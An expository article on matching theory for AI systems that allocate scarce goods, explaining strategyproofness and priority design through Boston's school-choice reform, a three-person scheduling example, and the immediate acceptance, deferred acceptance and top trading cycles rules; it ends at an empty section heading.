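# Strategyproofness and priority design for AI agents that allocate scarce goods

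## Allocating scarce goods without prices: the terms and one worked case

Matching theory is the branch of economics that studies how to allocate indivisible things, such as school places, dormitory rooms and donated kidneys, usually without money. It began with a short paper by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley in 1962. Sönmez and Ünver (2011) recount in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* that economists had almost forgotten the paper by 1984, when Alvin Roth showed that the American programme for placing new doctors in hospitals had used the paper's procedure, developed independently, since the 1950s.

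Strategyproofness and priority design both matter for AI systems that ration goods. An allocation method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misstating what they want. Priority design is the choice of who comes first for each good. Software already helps ration housing and food, and an AI assistant that serves a whole team will eventually receive more requests than it can grant.

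A *claimant* is a person or group that wants some of the scarce good. The *allocator* decides who gets what, and can be an office, a program or an AI model. An AI system's *principal* is a person it acts for, so an assistant that serves a team has several principals, who may want the same scarce good.

### Why there is no price

An auction would settle most disputes over a scarce good and discourage bidders from overstating their interest, since they might have to pay for it. Yet societies often refuse to use one. Roth (2007) argues in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that distaste for certain transactions limits what a market designer can do as firmly as technology does. He is especially interested in laws against buying and selling organs. This distaste varies from place to place, and Iran has a market for kidneys, as Das (2022) notes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation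 of Scarce Societal Resources*. For schools, the obstacle is the principle that public education should be free, which rules out raising tuition fees until demand matches the number of places.

A good can still have a price after its official price is abolished. Where a district sends every child to the nearest school, families buy their way into a school by moving house. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, model this with two districts, one school in each, and families whose tastes for districts and for schools are evenly spread and unrelated. Half of the families want to live in one district and use the other's school, and under this rule they have to give up one or the other. Letting families apply to either school solves the problem while both have room. Once one school is oversubscribed, somebody has to choose among the applicants. A lottery is the simplest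 way, but it ignores how strongly people feel, so a child who mildly prefers the school can win a seat over one who badly wants it.

### What an allocator needs instead

Without prices, an allocator works from reports, priorities and a rule.

A *report* is what a claimant tells the allocator, such as a ranking of the goods or a statement of need. The allocator can't see her actual preferences, and without prices, she may lose nothing by exaggerating.

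A *priority order* ranks the claimants for a given good and is fixed before they submit their reports. Different goods can have different orders. A school may put first the siblings of current pupils, children who live within walking distance, or those with high marks. Che and colleagues treat such orders as the policy of the school system. On that view, a school has no welfare of its own, and an allocation is good if it is good for pupils.

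Choosing the order is a question for political philosophy as much as for economics. Das draws on Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992), which examined how institutions ration goods in practice. Some use queues, lotteries or status. Others consider a person's welfare before the allocation, their welfare after it, or the improvement between the two. Homelessness services in most of the United States favour whoever is worst off beforehand. A selective school may favour whoever will be best off afterwards, even if the school itself adds little. Battlefield triage favours whoever would improve most, so it passes over both the lightly wounded and those beyond saving. Das does not think any one of these principles is best in every case. Organ waiting lists commonly favour the sickest patients, even though earlier transplants for healthier ones might save more life overall, because people fear a system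 that could abandon them.

He also lists four things that the designer of such a system should settle: what counts as a good outcome, how to predict outcomes for different people, how to optimise within the limits of fairness, and what incentives the system creates. Incentives, which Roth had raised in a review of Elster's book, are the easiest to overlook. Much of the work on fair algorithms assumes that the decision-maker already has accurate information about everyone.

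The *rule*, which economists call a "mechanism", turns reports and priorities into an allocation. It must produce an allocation for every possible set of reports, so we can ask what a claimant would have received if she had reported something else.

### Three roles for AI

An AI system can do all or part of the allocator's work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a machine-learned score to help ration supportive housing since August 2020. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the model estimates each applicant's risk of four outcomes over the next twelve months if she gets no housing: homelessness, a jail booking, a stay in a psychiatric ward, and four or more emergency room visits. Homelessness counts for half of the score and the other three for a sixth each. Staff use the score, which runs from 1 to 10, as decision support. Single people who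 score 10 and families who score at least 7 are the most likely to get a place. The score replaced a questionnaire that Allegheny County DHS describes as lengthy, distressing to applicants and unreliable. Because the score draws on administrative records, it depends much less on what applicants say about themselves.

Such a score is effectively a priority order, and the choice of which outcomes to predict changes people's places in it. The model did not predict homelessness until the county updated it in 2025. Given one applicant who later became homeless and one who did not, the old score ranked the first higher 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while the new score does so 68% of the time. The same change raised the share of men among single applicants with the top score from 68% to 77%, since men in the data became homeless more often than women. The county concludes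 that the update does not substantially shift the allocation, which is fair for race, where the shares hardly moved, but hard to accept for sex.

Food is the other well-documented case. Feeding America, a large American hunger-relief network, uses an algorithm to place unplanned donations, such as stock that a shop could not sell. Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes how it worked. The system ranked local agencies by factors such as distance and responsiveness, then offered the food to one agency at a time, giving each 90 minutes to answer. After four refusals it made no further offers. Nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste. Small pantries often let an offer lapse because nobody was free to check the system or they could not collect the food. The system in effect treated a lapsed offer as a sign that the pantry did not want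 the food, and then sent more offers to the agencies that usually accepted.

The researchers' redesign offers a donation to several agencies at once, gives them 45 minutes to respond, and uses a ranking to choose among those that accept. In simulations, it cut waste and spread donations more evenly. Feeding America adopted only some of the recommendations, including the shorter wait, so the simulations do not measure the gains from the system now in use.

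Neither of these systems is a general-purpose chatbot. In AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Sanmay Das* (2026), Das reports "a big push in the public sector" to ask large language models (LLMs) who should come first, but Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Street-Level AI* that such models ranked the same homeless households differently from one run to the next. Das also thinks that many horror stories about AI in social services are complaints about having any scoring system, and that the same complaints would apply if a clerk had added up the points.

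The second role is the *delegate*, an AI agent that submits reports or requests for one claimant. Its job is to get her a good outcome, regardless of how other claimants fare. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect such agents to make it easier to find out what people want, and so to make more market designs feasible. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) calls a setting where delegates deal with one another an "LLM-agent market", and compares free bargaining among them with the standard rules of matching theory.

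An AI system can also be a *translator*, which turns free text into the structured reports that a rule requires. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents one for assigning university courses. A student writes a paragraph about the timetable she would like. A language model uses it to answer a series of questions on her behalf about which of two sets of courses she would prefer, and a second model learns her preferences from the answers. The language model makes mistakes, but the paper proves that, with its training method, her true preferences still fit the answers best as long as more than half of them are right. In the paper's tests, over 71% were.

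Compared with a standard form, the method raised the value of the courses that students received by 19.3%. However, the students were simulated, with another language model writing their paragraphs, and every course had unlimited places. The test therefore measured how well the system learned what people want when they don't compete for seats and have no reason to misreport their preferences. Translation is already used in practice, though not directly in allocation. The charity 412 Food Rescue uses a language model to sort written feedback from its volunteers, and *RescueLens* (2025) reports that the model catches 96% of the problems they raise, though about three in ten of its flags are false alarms.

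### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose three colleagues share a machine with three time slots: morning, afternoon and night. Each needs one slot and prefers any slot to none. An AI assistant collects their rankings and assigns the slots. Whoever runs the machine has fixed the priorities in advance.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | afternoon | morning | night |
| Ben's ranking | morning | afternoon | night |
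| Chloe's ranking | morning | afternoon | night |
| Priority for the morning | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Priority for the afternoon | Ben | Ana | Chloe |
| Priority for the night | Ben | Ana | Chloe |

Ben and Chloe both want the morning slot most, but there is only one, so the assistant cannot give everyone their first choice. Somebody must also work at night, which all three rank last. With three people and three slots, there are six possible allocations.

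| Ana gets | Ben gets | Chloe gets | First choices met |
|---|---|---|---|
| afternoon | morning | night | 2 |
| afternoon | night | morning | 2 |
| night | morning | afternoon | 1 |
| night | afternoon | morning | 1 |
| morning | afternoon | night | 0 |
| morning | night | afternoon | 0 |

However intelligent the assistant is, it can only choose among the six rows. The standard definitions describe what might be good grounds for that choice.

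The notation μ(i) means the good that claimant i receives under the allocation μ. The expression x >ᵢ y means that i prefers x to y, and x ≥ᵢ y means that she prefers x to y or that they are the same good. The expression i ▷ₛ j means that i comes before j in the priority order for good s.

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no change could help one claimant without hurting another:

no allocation ν has ν(i) ≥ᵢ μ(i) for every i and ν(j) >ⱼ μ(j) for some j.

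The allocation in the last row of the table fails this test. Ana has the morning and Chloe has the afternoon, but each prefers the other's slot, and swapping would leave Ben no worse off. The test depends only on the claimants' preferences, so an allocation made without regard to priorities can pass it.

A claimant i has *justified envy* of j if she prefers j's good to her own and has higher priority for it:

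s >ᵢ μ(i) and i ▷ₛ j, where s = μ(j).

In the first row, Chloe works at night while Ben has the morning. She prefers the morning and comes before Ben in the priority order for that slot, so her envy is justified. She would also rather have Ana's afternoon, but that envy is not justified because Ana outranks her there. Sönmez and Ünver point out that in school assignment, a family in Chloe's position might take the school district to court.

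A *stable* allocation has no justified envy, leaves no wanted good unused and gives nobody something worse than nothing (written ∅):

no i has justified envy; if s >ᵢ μ(i), then s is full; and μ(i) ≥ᵢ ∅ for every i.

On the shared machine all the slots are in use and any slot beats none, so only the first condition needs checking.

Strategyproofness differs from these in being a property of a rule, since it concerns what would have happened under other reports. Let Pᵢ be claimant i's true ranking, Qᵢ any other ranking she could send, P₋ᵢ whatever the others send, and φᵢ the good that the rule gives her. The rule is *strategyproof* if

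φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) ≥ᵢ φᵢ(Qᵢ, P₋ᵢ) for every i, Pᵢ, Qᵢ and P₋ᵢ.

Strategyproofness is a strict requirement because it covers every set of reports the others might make, including dishonest ones. *Incentive compatible* is a wider term that also includes weaker guarantees, such as that honest reporting is in a claimant's interest when everyone else is honest too. Sönmez and Ünver give two practical reasons for wanting the strict version. It removes the advantage of people who are better at gaming a system, and it saves effort because a claimant has to work out only her own ranking, without guessing at other people's.

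Another reason, which Che and colleagues stress, is that the allocator never observes preferences. It can compute an allocation that is stable or efficient for the rankings it received, but if those rankings are wrong, the allocation may be neither.

Suppose the assistant accepts free text, and Ben writes that mornings suit him best but he could do nights if that helps the others. The assistant misreads this and records his ranking as night, morning, afternoon. The three recorded first choices now differ, so it grants them all, giving Ana the afternoon, Ben the night and Chloe the morning. According to its log, everyone got their first choice, but Ben has the slot he likes least. The log would be the same if he had really preferred nights, and the allocation would then be right.

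Ben could also deliberately change the ranking he submits. If he puts the afternoon first, he competes with Ana for the afternoon, where he has the highest priority, instead of with Chloe for the morning, where he has the lowest. The assistant can't tell whether his preferences have actually changed. Whether the new ranking gets him a better slot depends on the rule the assistant follows.

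## The immediate acceptance rule and how it rewards strategic ranking

Under the immediate acceptance rule, Ben gets a better slot by lying. The rule, which economists also call the Boston mechanism, satisfies as many first choices as it can before it considers anybody's second choice. It works in rounds:

1. Each claimant applies for the good she ranked first. If there are too many applicants for a good, those with the highest priority get it. These acceptances are final.
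2. Claimants who are still without a good apply for the one they ranked second. Whatever remains goes to them in order of priority.
3. Third choices follow in the same way, and so on down the lists.

Suppose everyone sharing the machine ranks the slots honestly. In the first round, Ana applies for the afternoon, while Ben and Chloe apply for the morning. Ana gets the afternoon because no one else applied for it, and Chloe gets the morning because she has higher priority for it than Ben. In the second round, Ben applies for the afternoon. He has the highest priority of the three for that slot, but Ana already has it, so he ends up with the night.

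Now suppose Ben ranks the afternoon first. He competes with Ana in the first round and wins, and Chloe gets the morning unopposed. Ana applies for the morning in the second round. Nobody outranks her there, but Chloe already has the slot, so Ana gets the night. Ben now gets his second-best slot instead of his worst, while Ana gets her worst instead of her best.

Ana could have protected herself by ranking the morning first. If Ben is misreporting, she then gets the morning instead of the night. If Ben is honest, she gives up the afternoon, which she would have gotten by ranking it first. Her best ranking therefore depends on what she expects Ben to do.

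| Who misreports | Ana gets | Ben gets | Chloe gets | Stated first choices met | True first choices met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | afternoon | night | morning | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | night | afternoon | morning | 2 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben | morning | afternoon | night | 2 | 0 |

In every row, the assistant's log would record that two of the three people got their reported first choice. In the last row, nobody gets her true first choice, yet none of the three can do better by changing only her own ranking.

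The cause is that the position a claimant gives a good counts before her priority for it. Let rᵢ(s) be the position of good s in claimant i's report, so that 1 means first. The order in which the rule actually serves people is then:

i comes before j for good s if rᵢ(s) < rⱼ(s), or if rᵢ(s) = rⱼ(s) and i ▷ₛ j.

The allocator fixes the priority order ▷ₛ in advance, but the claimants choose the ranks r that they report. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), who began the debate over this rule in school choice, pointed out that pupils with high priority at a school lose that priority unless they rank the school first.

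### What Boston's families did

Boston's public schools used the rule from 1999 to 2005. Families could rank up to five schools. Each school gave priority to children with a brother or sister there and, for half of its seats, to children within walking distance. A lottery broke ties. The system worked well by the usual measure, the share of pupils who got their stated first choice. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports that this share was between 77% and 86% in 2001–02, depending on the grade.

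The city's own guide for parents hinted at the reason for those figures by advising families who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to consider less popular schools. The West Zone Parents Group, a group of about 180 parents, recommended two strategies in the minutes of its introductory meeting in October 2003. Parents could put first a school they liked that had spare places, or they could gamble on a popular school and list a less popular one as a "safe" second choice. In the group's emails, members estimated how many siblings would enter a given school that year and how many other families meant to put it first. One member worried that a school had become so popular that it might be worth listing only in first place.

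These parents had understood that a school fills up in the first round if more children rank it first than it has seats. A child who ranks it second then can't get in, whatever her family's preferences are, and her third choice may also be full by the time the rule reaches it. Some families clearly took this into account. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 seats, had 151 children who ranked it first and only 45 who ranked it second.

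Many others did not. The Timilty, a middle school with 263 seats, was the first choice of 618 children. Another 536 listed it second and 388 listed it third, though they had no chance of a place there. Across the three main entry grades, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that 2,910 of 15,135 pupils put two such oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists. Of these, 782 got none of the schools they had listed. The city generally sent unplaced children who stayed in the system to the nearest school with room, where test scores were lower on average than at the schools their families had listed.

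The share of this due to bad strategy is harder to estimate. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a place by deleting the wasted second choice. In a broader test, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that 64% of the 159 unplaced kindergarten applicants who had listed more than one school could have got one of their other choices by removing oversubscribed schools from the top of the list. But some of those families may have preferred to gamble on a favourite. The calculation also changes one child's list at a time, and a child who gains a seat this way may take it from another.

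### An experiment with known preferences

Researchers could not tell from Boston's records how many families were misreporting, because the records contained only the rankings families submitted. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by paying participants according to the "school" they receive, so the researchers know which schools each participant should prefer.

*School choice* (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) describes such an experiment with 432 participants at the University of Michigan. In each session, 36 people competed for 36 places at seven schools, two of which had only three places each. Every participant had priority at one "district" school. In half the sessions, the payments made the two small schools popular, as good schools are in a real city, and ranged from $16 for a first choice to $2 for a last. In the other half, the payments were random. Participants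 knew only their own payments. They had 15 minutes to study the instructions and submit a ranking, and they played only once.

| Share who ranked honestly | Realistic preferences | Random preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72.2% | 55.6% |

Boston later adopted deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof. The comparison is slightly harsher on immediate acceptance, because a ranking under that rule generally counted as honest only if the whole list was true. Under deferred acceptance, the list had to be true only down to the district school, since each participant was sure of a place there and schools ranked below it could not affect the outcome. Even so, the pattern of misreporting suggests strategy more than carelessness. With realistic preferences, about three quarters of participants under immediate acceptance moved their district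 school up the list. Participants whose true favourite was one of the small schools were less likely to be honest than others.

The experiment also shows that a first-choice rate can be a poor measure of how many people get the school they most want. Under immediate acceptance, 70.8% of participants got the school they ranked first, close to the rates real districts were publishing, but only 28.5% got the school they wanted most. The participants were students playing for a few dollars, so the exact gap may differ for parents.

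### Who loses

Boston's officials came to see this as a question of fairness. In 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategyproof rule because he said it "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise or do it badly. At a public hearing that June, a father who had been through the process 12 times with four children said he had told other parents not to rank their favourite school first. He said that parents who understood the advice were angry and that those who never heard it got hurt. In July the School Committee voted unanimously to replace the immediate acceptance rule.

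The leader of the West Zone Parents Group had spoken against the change and asked for more resources to help parents make informed choices, even though the new rule would have spared the group's members a good deal of work. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) offers an explanation. In its model, sincere families always report their true ranking, while sophisticated families choose the ranking that serves them best given what everyone else submits. The paper studies the equilibria, which are sets of rankings in which no sophisticated family could do better by changing its own.

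The main result is that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable allocations under a different priority order. Each school's new order starts with a group containing all the sophisticated families and the sincere families who rank that school first. Sincere families who rank it second come next, then those who rank it third, and so on. The original priorities apply only within each group. A sincere family therefore loses its priority to sophisticated families at every school except its first choice.

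On the shared machine, suppose that Ana is always honest while Ben and Chloe are strategic. Ana keeps her place in the priority order for the afternoon, where Ben already outranks her, but drops from first to last for the morning, behind Chloe and Ben. Under the original priorities, the only stable allocation gives Ana the morning and Chloe the night. Under the altered priorities, the only stable allocation gives Ben the afternoon, Chloe the morning and Ana the night. Ana therefore loses the morning because she is honest, and Chloe gains it without lying because her honest ranking is also her best one.

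Pathak and Sönmez also prove that sophisticated families do at least as well in their best equilibrium under immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance. If a sincere family learns to strategise, it does no worse than before, and the families who were already sophisticated do no better. So the parents' group had something to lose from a strategyproof rule and little to gain from teaching outsiders. Pathak and Sönmez suggest that the group may have served partly to coordinate its own members.

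Some honest claimants can still do better under immediate acceptance. When all three colleagues are honest, Ana and Chloe do better than in the stable allocation, and Ben does worse. Sincere families can likewise gain at the expense of other sincere families. The model also gives every pupil a distinct place in each school's order, whereas in most cities large groups share the same priority and a lottery separates them. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large markets with shared priorities and found that many sincere students prefer immediate acceptance while many others prefer deferred acceptance, and that sophisticated students are split in the same way.

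I would expect the fairness complaint to survive this, though in a narrower form.

A city that gives priority to siblings or neighbours presumably wants them to benefit whether or not their parents know how to rank schools strategically. Boston's data provide less evidence on whether poorer families lost out more. Among children who listed two oversubscribed schools, went unplaced and stayed in the system, the share with subsidised school lunches was only slightly above the average.

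### Chicago and England

Two later reforms suggest that Boston was not an exception, even though economists had argued for reform there. As far as Pathak and Sönmez (2013) could establish in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, economists did not guide either of the later reforms.

In the autumn of 2009 more than 14,000 children applied for 3,040 places at Chicago's nine selective high schools. The city ranked applicants by a composite score and used immediate acceptance with four rounds. After working out the placements, officials noticed that the system was rejecting children with high scores because of the order in which they had listed the schools. A child who ranked Northside first and narrowly missed it would probably find that Whitney Young, another highly competitive school, had already filled up with children who had ranked it first, some of them with lower scores.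 "I couldn't believe it," the head of the school system, Ron Huberman, told the *Chicago Sun-Times*. The city discarded the rankings and asked every applicant to rank the schools again under a different rule. Applicants could also manipulate that rule, though it was less manipulable by the measure that Pathak and Sönmez propose.

England had acted two years earlier, when its 2007 School Admissions Code prohibited schools from giving priority to children according to where their parents had ranked other schools, a practice known as "first preference first". The ban covered more than 150 local authorities. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, said that the practice "forces many parents to play an 'admissions game' with their children's future". In England too, several authorities moved to rules that parents could still manipulate. Officials in both countries were apparently willing to accept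 some scope for strategy, but not as much as the old rules allowed.

The rule is still in use. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists college admissions in China and public schools in Charlotte, Beijing and Barcelona among the settings where researchers have found it or a variant.

### The case for the rule

The best defence of immediate acceptance is that it can take account of how strongly people want things. If everyone submits the same honest ranking and nobody has priority, a strategyproof rule such as deferred acceptance can only hold a lottery, which ignores the strength of people's preferences. Under immediate acceptance, a claimant has to decide whether to rank her favourite first and risk losing her second choice, and her decision reveals something about how much she wants her favourite. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu,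 Che and Yasuda, 2011) showed that this information can make everyone better off.

In one example, there are three claimants and three goods, with one unit of each good. All three rank the goods in the same order, but the third claimant cares less than the others about the difference between the best and the second best.

| | Best good | Second good | Worst good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
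| Claimant 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In a plain lottery, each claimant has a one-in-three chance of each good. The values in each row add up to 1, so each claimant's expected value is 1/3.

Under immediate acceptance, claimant 3 can rank the second-best good first. Nobody else does, so she is certain to get it, which is worth 0.4 to her. Claimants 1 and 2 both apply for the best good, and each has an even chance of getting it. The loser gets the worst good, because claimant 3 has already taken the second-best. Claimants 1 and 2 therefore each expect ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4. The expected value for each of the three claimants is a fifth higher than under the lottery.

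None of them has a reason to change her report. If claimant 3 went back to her honest ranking, all three would compete for the best good and her expected value would again be 1/3. If claimant 1 put the second good first, she would have an even chance of getting it and would otherwise get nothing of value. That good is worth 0.2 to her, so her expected value would be 0.1.

Naive claimants are not harmed here either. If claimant 1 is naive and ranks honestly, she still gets 0.4, since honesty is her best strategy and claimant 3 is no longer competing. If claimant 3 is naive, everyone gets 1/3, as in the lottery. At least where its conditions hold, this result answers the fairness complaint.

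Those conditions are demanding, since the theorem requires all claimants to rank the goods in the same order and nobody to have priority. Troyan, reviewing this line of work, adds the condition that participants have limited information about one another's preferences. The first condition roughly holds in some allocations, such as one where everybody agrees which time slots are best. But people complained in Boston because of priorities, which siblings and neighbours stood to lose. The web appendix to Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda's *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* considers strict priorities, with the same common ranking and full information. It proves that when one naive student becomes strategic, she does no worse than before and no other student does better. Pathak and Sönmez reply more generally that the defence's results come from specific environments, and that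 the comparison between the two rules can easily change with the assumptions.

The defence is strongest where claimants have equal priority, rank the options in the same order and differ mainly in how much they care. None of these conditions holds on the shared machine, where Ana's favourite slot differs from the others' and the operator has set priorities that presumably serve some purpose.

### An assistant told to maximise first choices

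A manager using an AI assistant to allocate the slots might well tell it to give as many people as possible their first choice. The instruction sounds neutral and is easy to check. None of the studies above tested such an assistant, so what follows is inferred from how the rule works.

To meet the most first choices, the assistant has to fill every oversubscribed good entirely with people who ranked it first, because giving a place to anyone else would leave unmet a first choice that it could have met. Somebody who ranks such a good second therefore has no chance of getting it, however high her priority, as Boston's parents discovered. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the objective itself causes it.

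The instruction doesn't specify how to choose among people with the same first choice. If the assistant uses the fixed priorities, Ben's trick works as before. When he claims to want the afternoon most, Chloe is the only one who has put the morning first, so the assistant must give it to her. Ben then gets the afternoon because he has higher priority for it than Ana. If the assistant breaks ties by lottery, this lie no longer helps him, but claimant 3 in the example above would still gain from hers.

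Colleagues might exploit this if they notice it. Boston's families had to learn from each other and from published application figures, and most went through the process only once every few years. People who share a machine might submit rankings every week and see the results immediately, and an AI delegate could work out the best ranking for them.

The manager would have trouble seeing any of this in the assistant's results, and switching to a strategyproof rule could make the results look worse. Before Boston changed its rule, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran both rules on the same kindergarten rankings from 2001–02. Immediate acceptance gave 77.9% of the children their stated first choice, and deferred acceptance gave 73.7%. The researchers warned that the school system would have to prepare the public for a lower figure.

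## Three rules under which honest ranking is safe

Under immediate acceptance, Ben gained by lying because his chance of getting the afternoon depended on where he ranked it. Serial dictatorship, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles remove that dependence and are strategyproof.

### Serial dictatorship

Serial dictatorship puts the claimants in a single order and lets them choose in turn:

1. The first claimant gets the good she ranked highest.
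2. The second gets the good she ranked highest among those that remain.
3. The allocator continues down the order until the claimants or the goods run out.

Some American universities allocate dormitory rooms this way after drawing the order by lottery. According to *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson, 2022), New York City uses the rule in the last round of its school admissions, when there is no time to collect the schools' own rankings.

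The shared machine has different priorities for different slots, but serial dictatorship can use only one order. Suppose the operator uses the afternoon's order (Ben, Ana, Chloe) for every slot. Ben takes the morning, Ana takes the afternoon and Chloe gets the night. If the operator draws the order by lottery instead, Ana has a two-in-three chance of the afternoon and otherwise gets the night. Ben and Chloe each have a one-in-two chance of the morning, a one-in-six chance of the afternoon and a one-in-three chance of the night.

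Honest ranking is safe under this rule because no claimant can change which goods are available when her turn comes. The people before her choose according to their own reports, and the people after her choose only from what she leaves. The rule gives her whichever available good she ranks highest in her report. A true report therefore gets her the best available good, while a false one gets her either the same good or a worse one.

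This proof holds only if the allocator sets the order without looking at the reports. If an assistant reads everyone's messages before deciding who goes first, the rule is not strategyproof, even if people then choose in turn, because claimants can write their messages to get an earlier turn.

### Deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance lets the operator keep a separate priority order for each slot. Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, introduced it as a way of admitting students to colleges. One of the problems they described would have been familiar to Boston's parents: an applicant who has to tell a college that it is his third choice may fear that this hurts his chances. The rule works as follows:

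1. Each claimant applies for the good she ranked first. For each good, the allocator provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, as far as supply allows, and rejects the others.
2. Each rejected claimant applies for the next good on her list. The allocator compares the new applicants with the people it has already accepted for that good, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
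3. The allocator repeats the second step until nobody it has rejected has anywhere left to apply. The acceptances then become final.

On the shared machine this takes five rounds.

| Round | New applications | Rejected | Provisional acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana for the afternoon; Ben and Chloe for the morning | Ben | Ana afternoon, Chloe morning |
| 2 | Ben for the afternoon | Ana | Ben afternoon, Chloe morning |
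| 3 | Ana for the morning | Chloe | Ana morning, Ben afternoon |
| 4 | Chloe for the afternoon | Chloe | Ana morning, Ben afternoon |
| 5 | Chloe for the night | nobody | Ana morning, Ben afternoon, Chloe night |

The first round is the same as under immediate acceptance. The second differs because Ben can use his priority for the afternoon even though he ranked it second. Five rounds is also the most that three claimants and three single slots can need, since Gale and Shapley give the maximum for n of each as n² − 2n + 2.

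The result is always stable. If Chloe prefers some slot to the one she received, she must have applied for it and lost it to someone with higher priority. After that, the allocator replaces the holder only with someone whose priority is higher still. Chloe therefore cannot have justified envy of whoever ends up with the slot.

Gale and Shapley also proved that every claimant does at least as well as in any other stable allocation. Call a good possible for a claimant if some stable allocation gives it to her. Suppose nobody has yet lost a good that was possible for her, and Ana now loses good s to Ben. Ben applied in order of preference, so he likes s better than any other good possible for him. Any stable allocation that gave s to Ana would leave Ben with something he liked less, although he has higher priority than Ana for s. His envy would be justified, so no such allocation can be stable,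 and s was never possible for Ana. Repeating the argument for each rejection shows that nobody ever loses a possible good. The best stable allocation can still be inefficient, as it is here, where Ana and Ben would both like to swap.

Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that honesty was safe, which Gale and Shapley had not done. Alvin Roth also proved it in 1982. The proof sketch below follows Kandasamy's lecture slides, *Mechanism Design without Money*. It assumes one unit of each good and has the allocator handle applications one at a time, which does not affect the result.

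Suppose a claimant could gain by lying. Let μ be the allocation when she is honest and ν the allocation when she lies, with everyone else's reports unchanged. We can treat the other reports as true, since the claim has to hold whatever they are. The gainers are everyone who prefers ν to μ, including the liar.

1. *The gainers only exchange goods among themselves.* Take a gainer who gets good s in ν. In the honest run she applied for s and lost it, so whoever holds s in μ has higher priority for it than she does. If that holder is the liar, she is a gainer already. If not, she must get something better than s in ν, because otherwise she would have justified envy there, and ν is stable for the reports that people sent. So every good that a gainer gets in ν belonged to a gainer in μ. Since the numbers are equal, the two sets of goods are the same.
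2. *Consider the last application by a gainer in the honest run.* Suppose a makes it, for good s, which she keeps. By the first step, another gainer, b, gets s in ν. She prefers s to what she has in μ, so she applied for it earlier in the honest run and lost it. Somebody else, c, therefore held s when a applied, and c has higher priority for s than b does. The allocator rejects c to make room for a.
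3. *That produces a contradiction.* If c were a gainer, she would have to apply again after a, but a's application was the last by any gainer. So c does no better in ν than in μ, where she has something she likes less than s. In ν she therefore prefers s to her own good, and b holds s despite having lower priority. That is justified envy, which a stable allocation rules out. No such lie can exist.

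If Ben tries his old trick of ranking the afternoon first, he displaces Ana immediately, she applies for the morning and displaces Chloe, and Chloe ends up with the night. All three get the same slots as when he ranks honestly.

### Top trading cycles

Top trading cycles comes from a 1974 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf about a market in which each trader owns one house and nobody uses money. They credited the method to David Gale. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez later adapted it to school places by treating the highest priority at a school as something that a pupil can trade. The allocator proceeds as follows:

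1. It draws an arrow from each claimant to the good she ranks highest among those left, and from each good to the remaining claimant with the highest priority for it.
2. It looks for closed loops. There must be at least one, because anybody who keeps following arrows among a finite number of claimants and goods eventually returns to a place she has already visited.
3. It gives each claimant in a loop the good her arrow leads to, removes those claimants and goods, and draws new arrows for the rest.

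On the shared machine, Ana's arrow leads to the afternoon, the afternoon's to Ben, Ben's to the morning, and the morning's back to Ana. Ana gets the afternoon and Ben gets the morning, so in effect they have traded priorities. Chloe gets the night, the only slot left. This is the allocation in which Chloe has justified envy of Ben, so it is not stable.

It is, however, efficient in general. Claimants who leave in the first step get their first choices. Those who leave later could do better only by taking a good from someone who left earlier, which would make that person worse off.

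The method also produces the same allocation as a market with prices. Roth (1982) explains in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that if houses that leave in the same step have equal prices, and those that leave earlier cost more, each trader gets the best house she could buy by selling her own. Roth and Postlewaite showed in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that this is the only allocation market prices could support when nobody is indifferent between two houses.

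Roth's proof that honesty is safe depends on two facts about the arrows. First, until a claimant leaves, her report does not affect who else leaves or when, because the loops that remove other people do not contain her arrow. Second, any path of arrows from a good to her stays in place until she leaves, because a loop that contained any part of the path would have to pass through her.

Suppose that she leaves at step u if she is honest, and that by lying she would leave at step t with good s.

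- If t comes before u, a path led from s to her at step t. The same path existed in the honest run and was still there at step u, so s was still available.
- If t is the same as u or later, s was also available at step u, because the two runs are identical until she leaves.

Either way, she could have had s at step u, when her honest report gave her the best good left, so she got s or something better. Boston's parents had good reason to take a second-best school early, before it filled up, but under top trading cycles any good a claimant could get early will still be available to her later.

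School systems have mostly adopted deferred acceptance. Che and colleagues recount that New Orleans used top trading cycles for one year before switching to deferred acceptance. The Swedish municipality of Oxelösund has also used top trading cycles. If every good has the same priority order, the choice between the two rules makes no difference, because both give the same result as serial dictatorship.

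### The menu that other people's reports create

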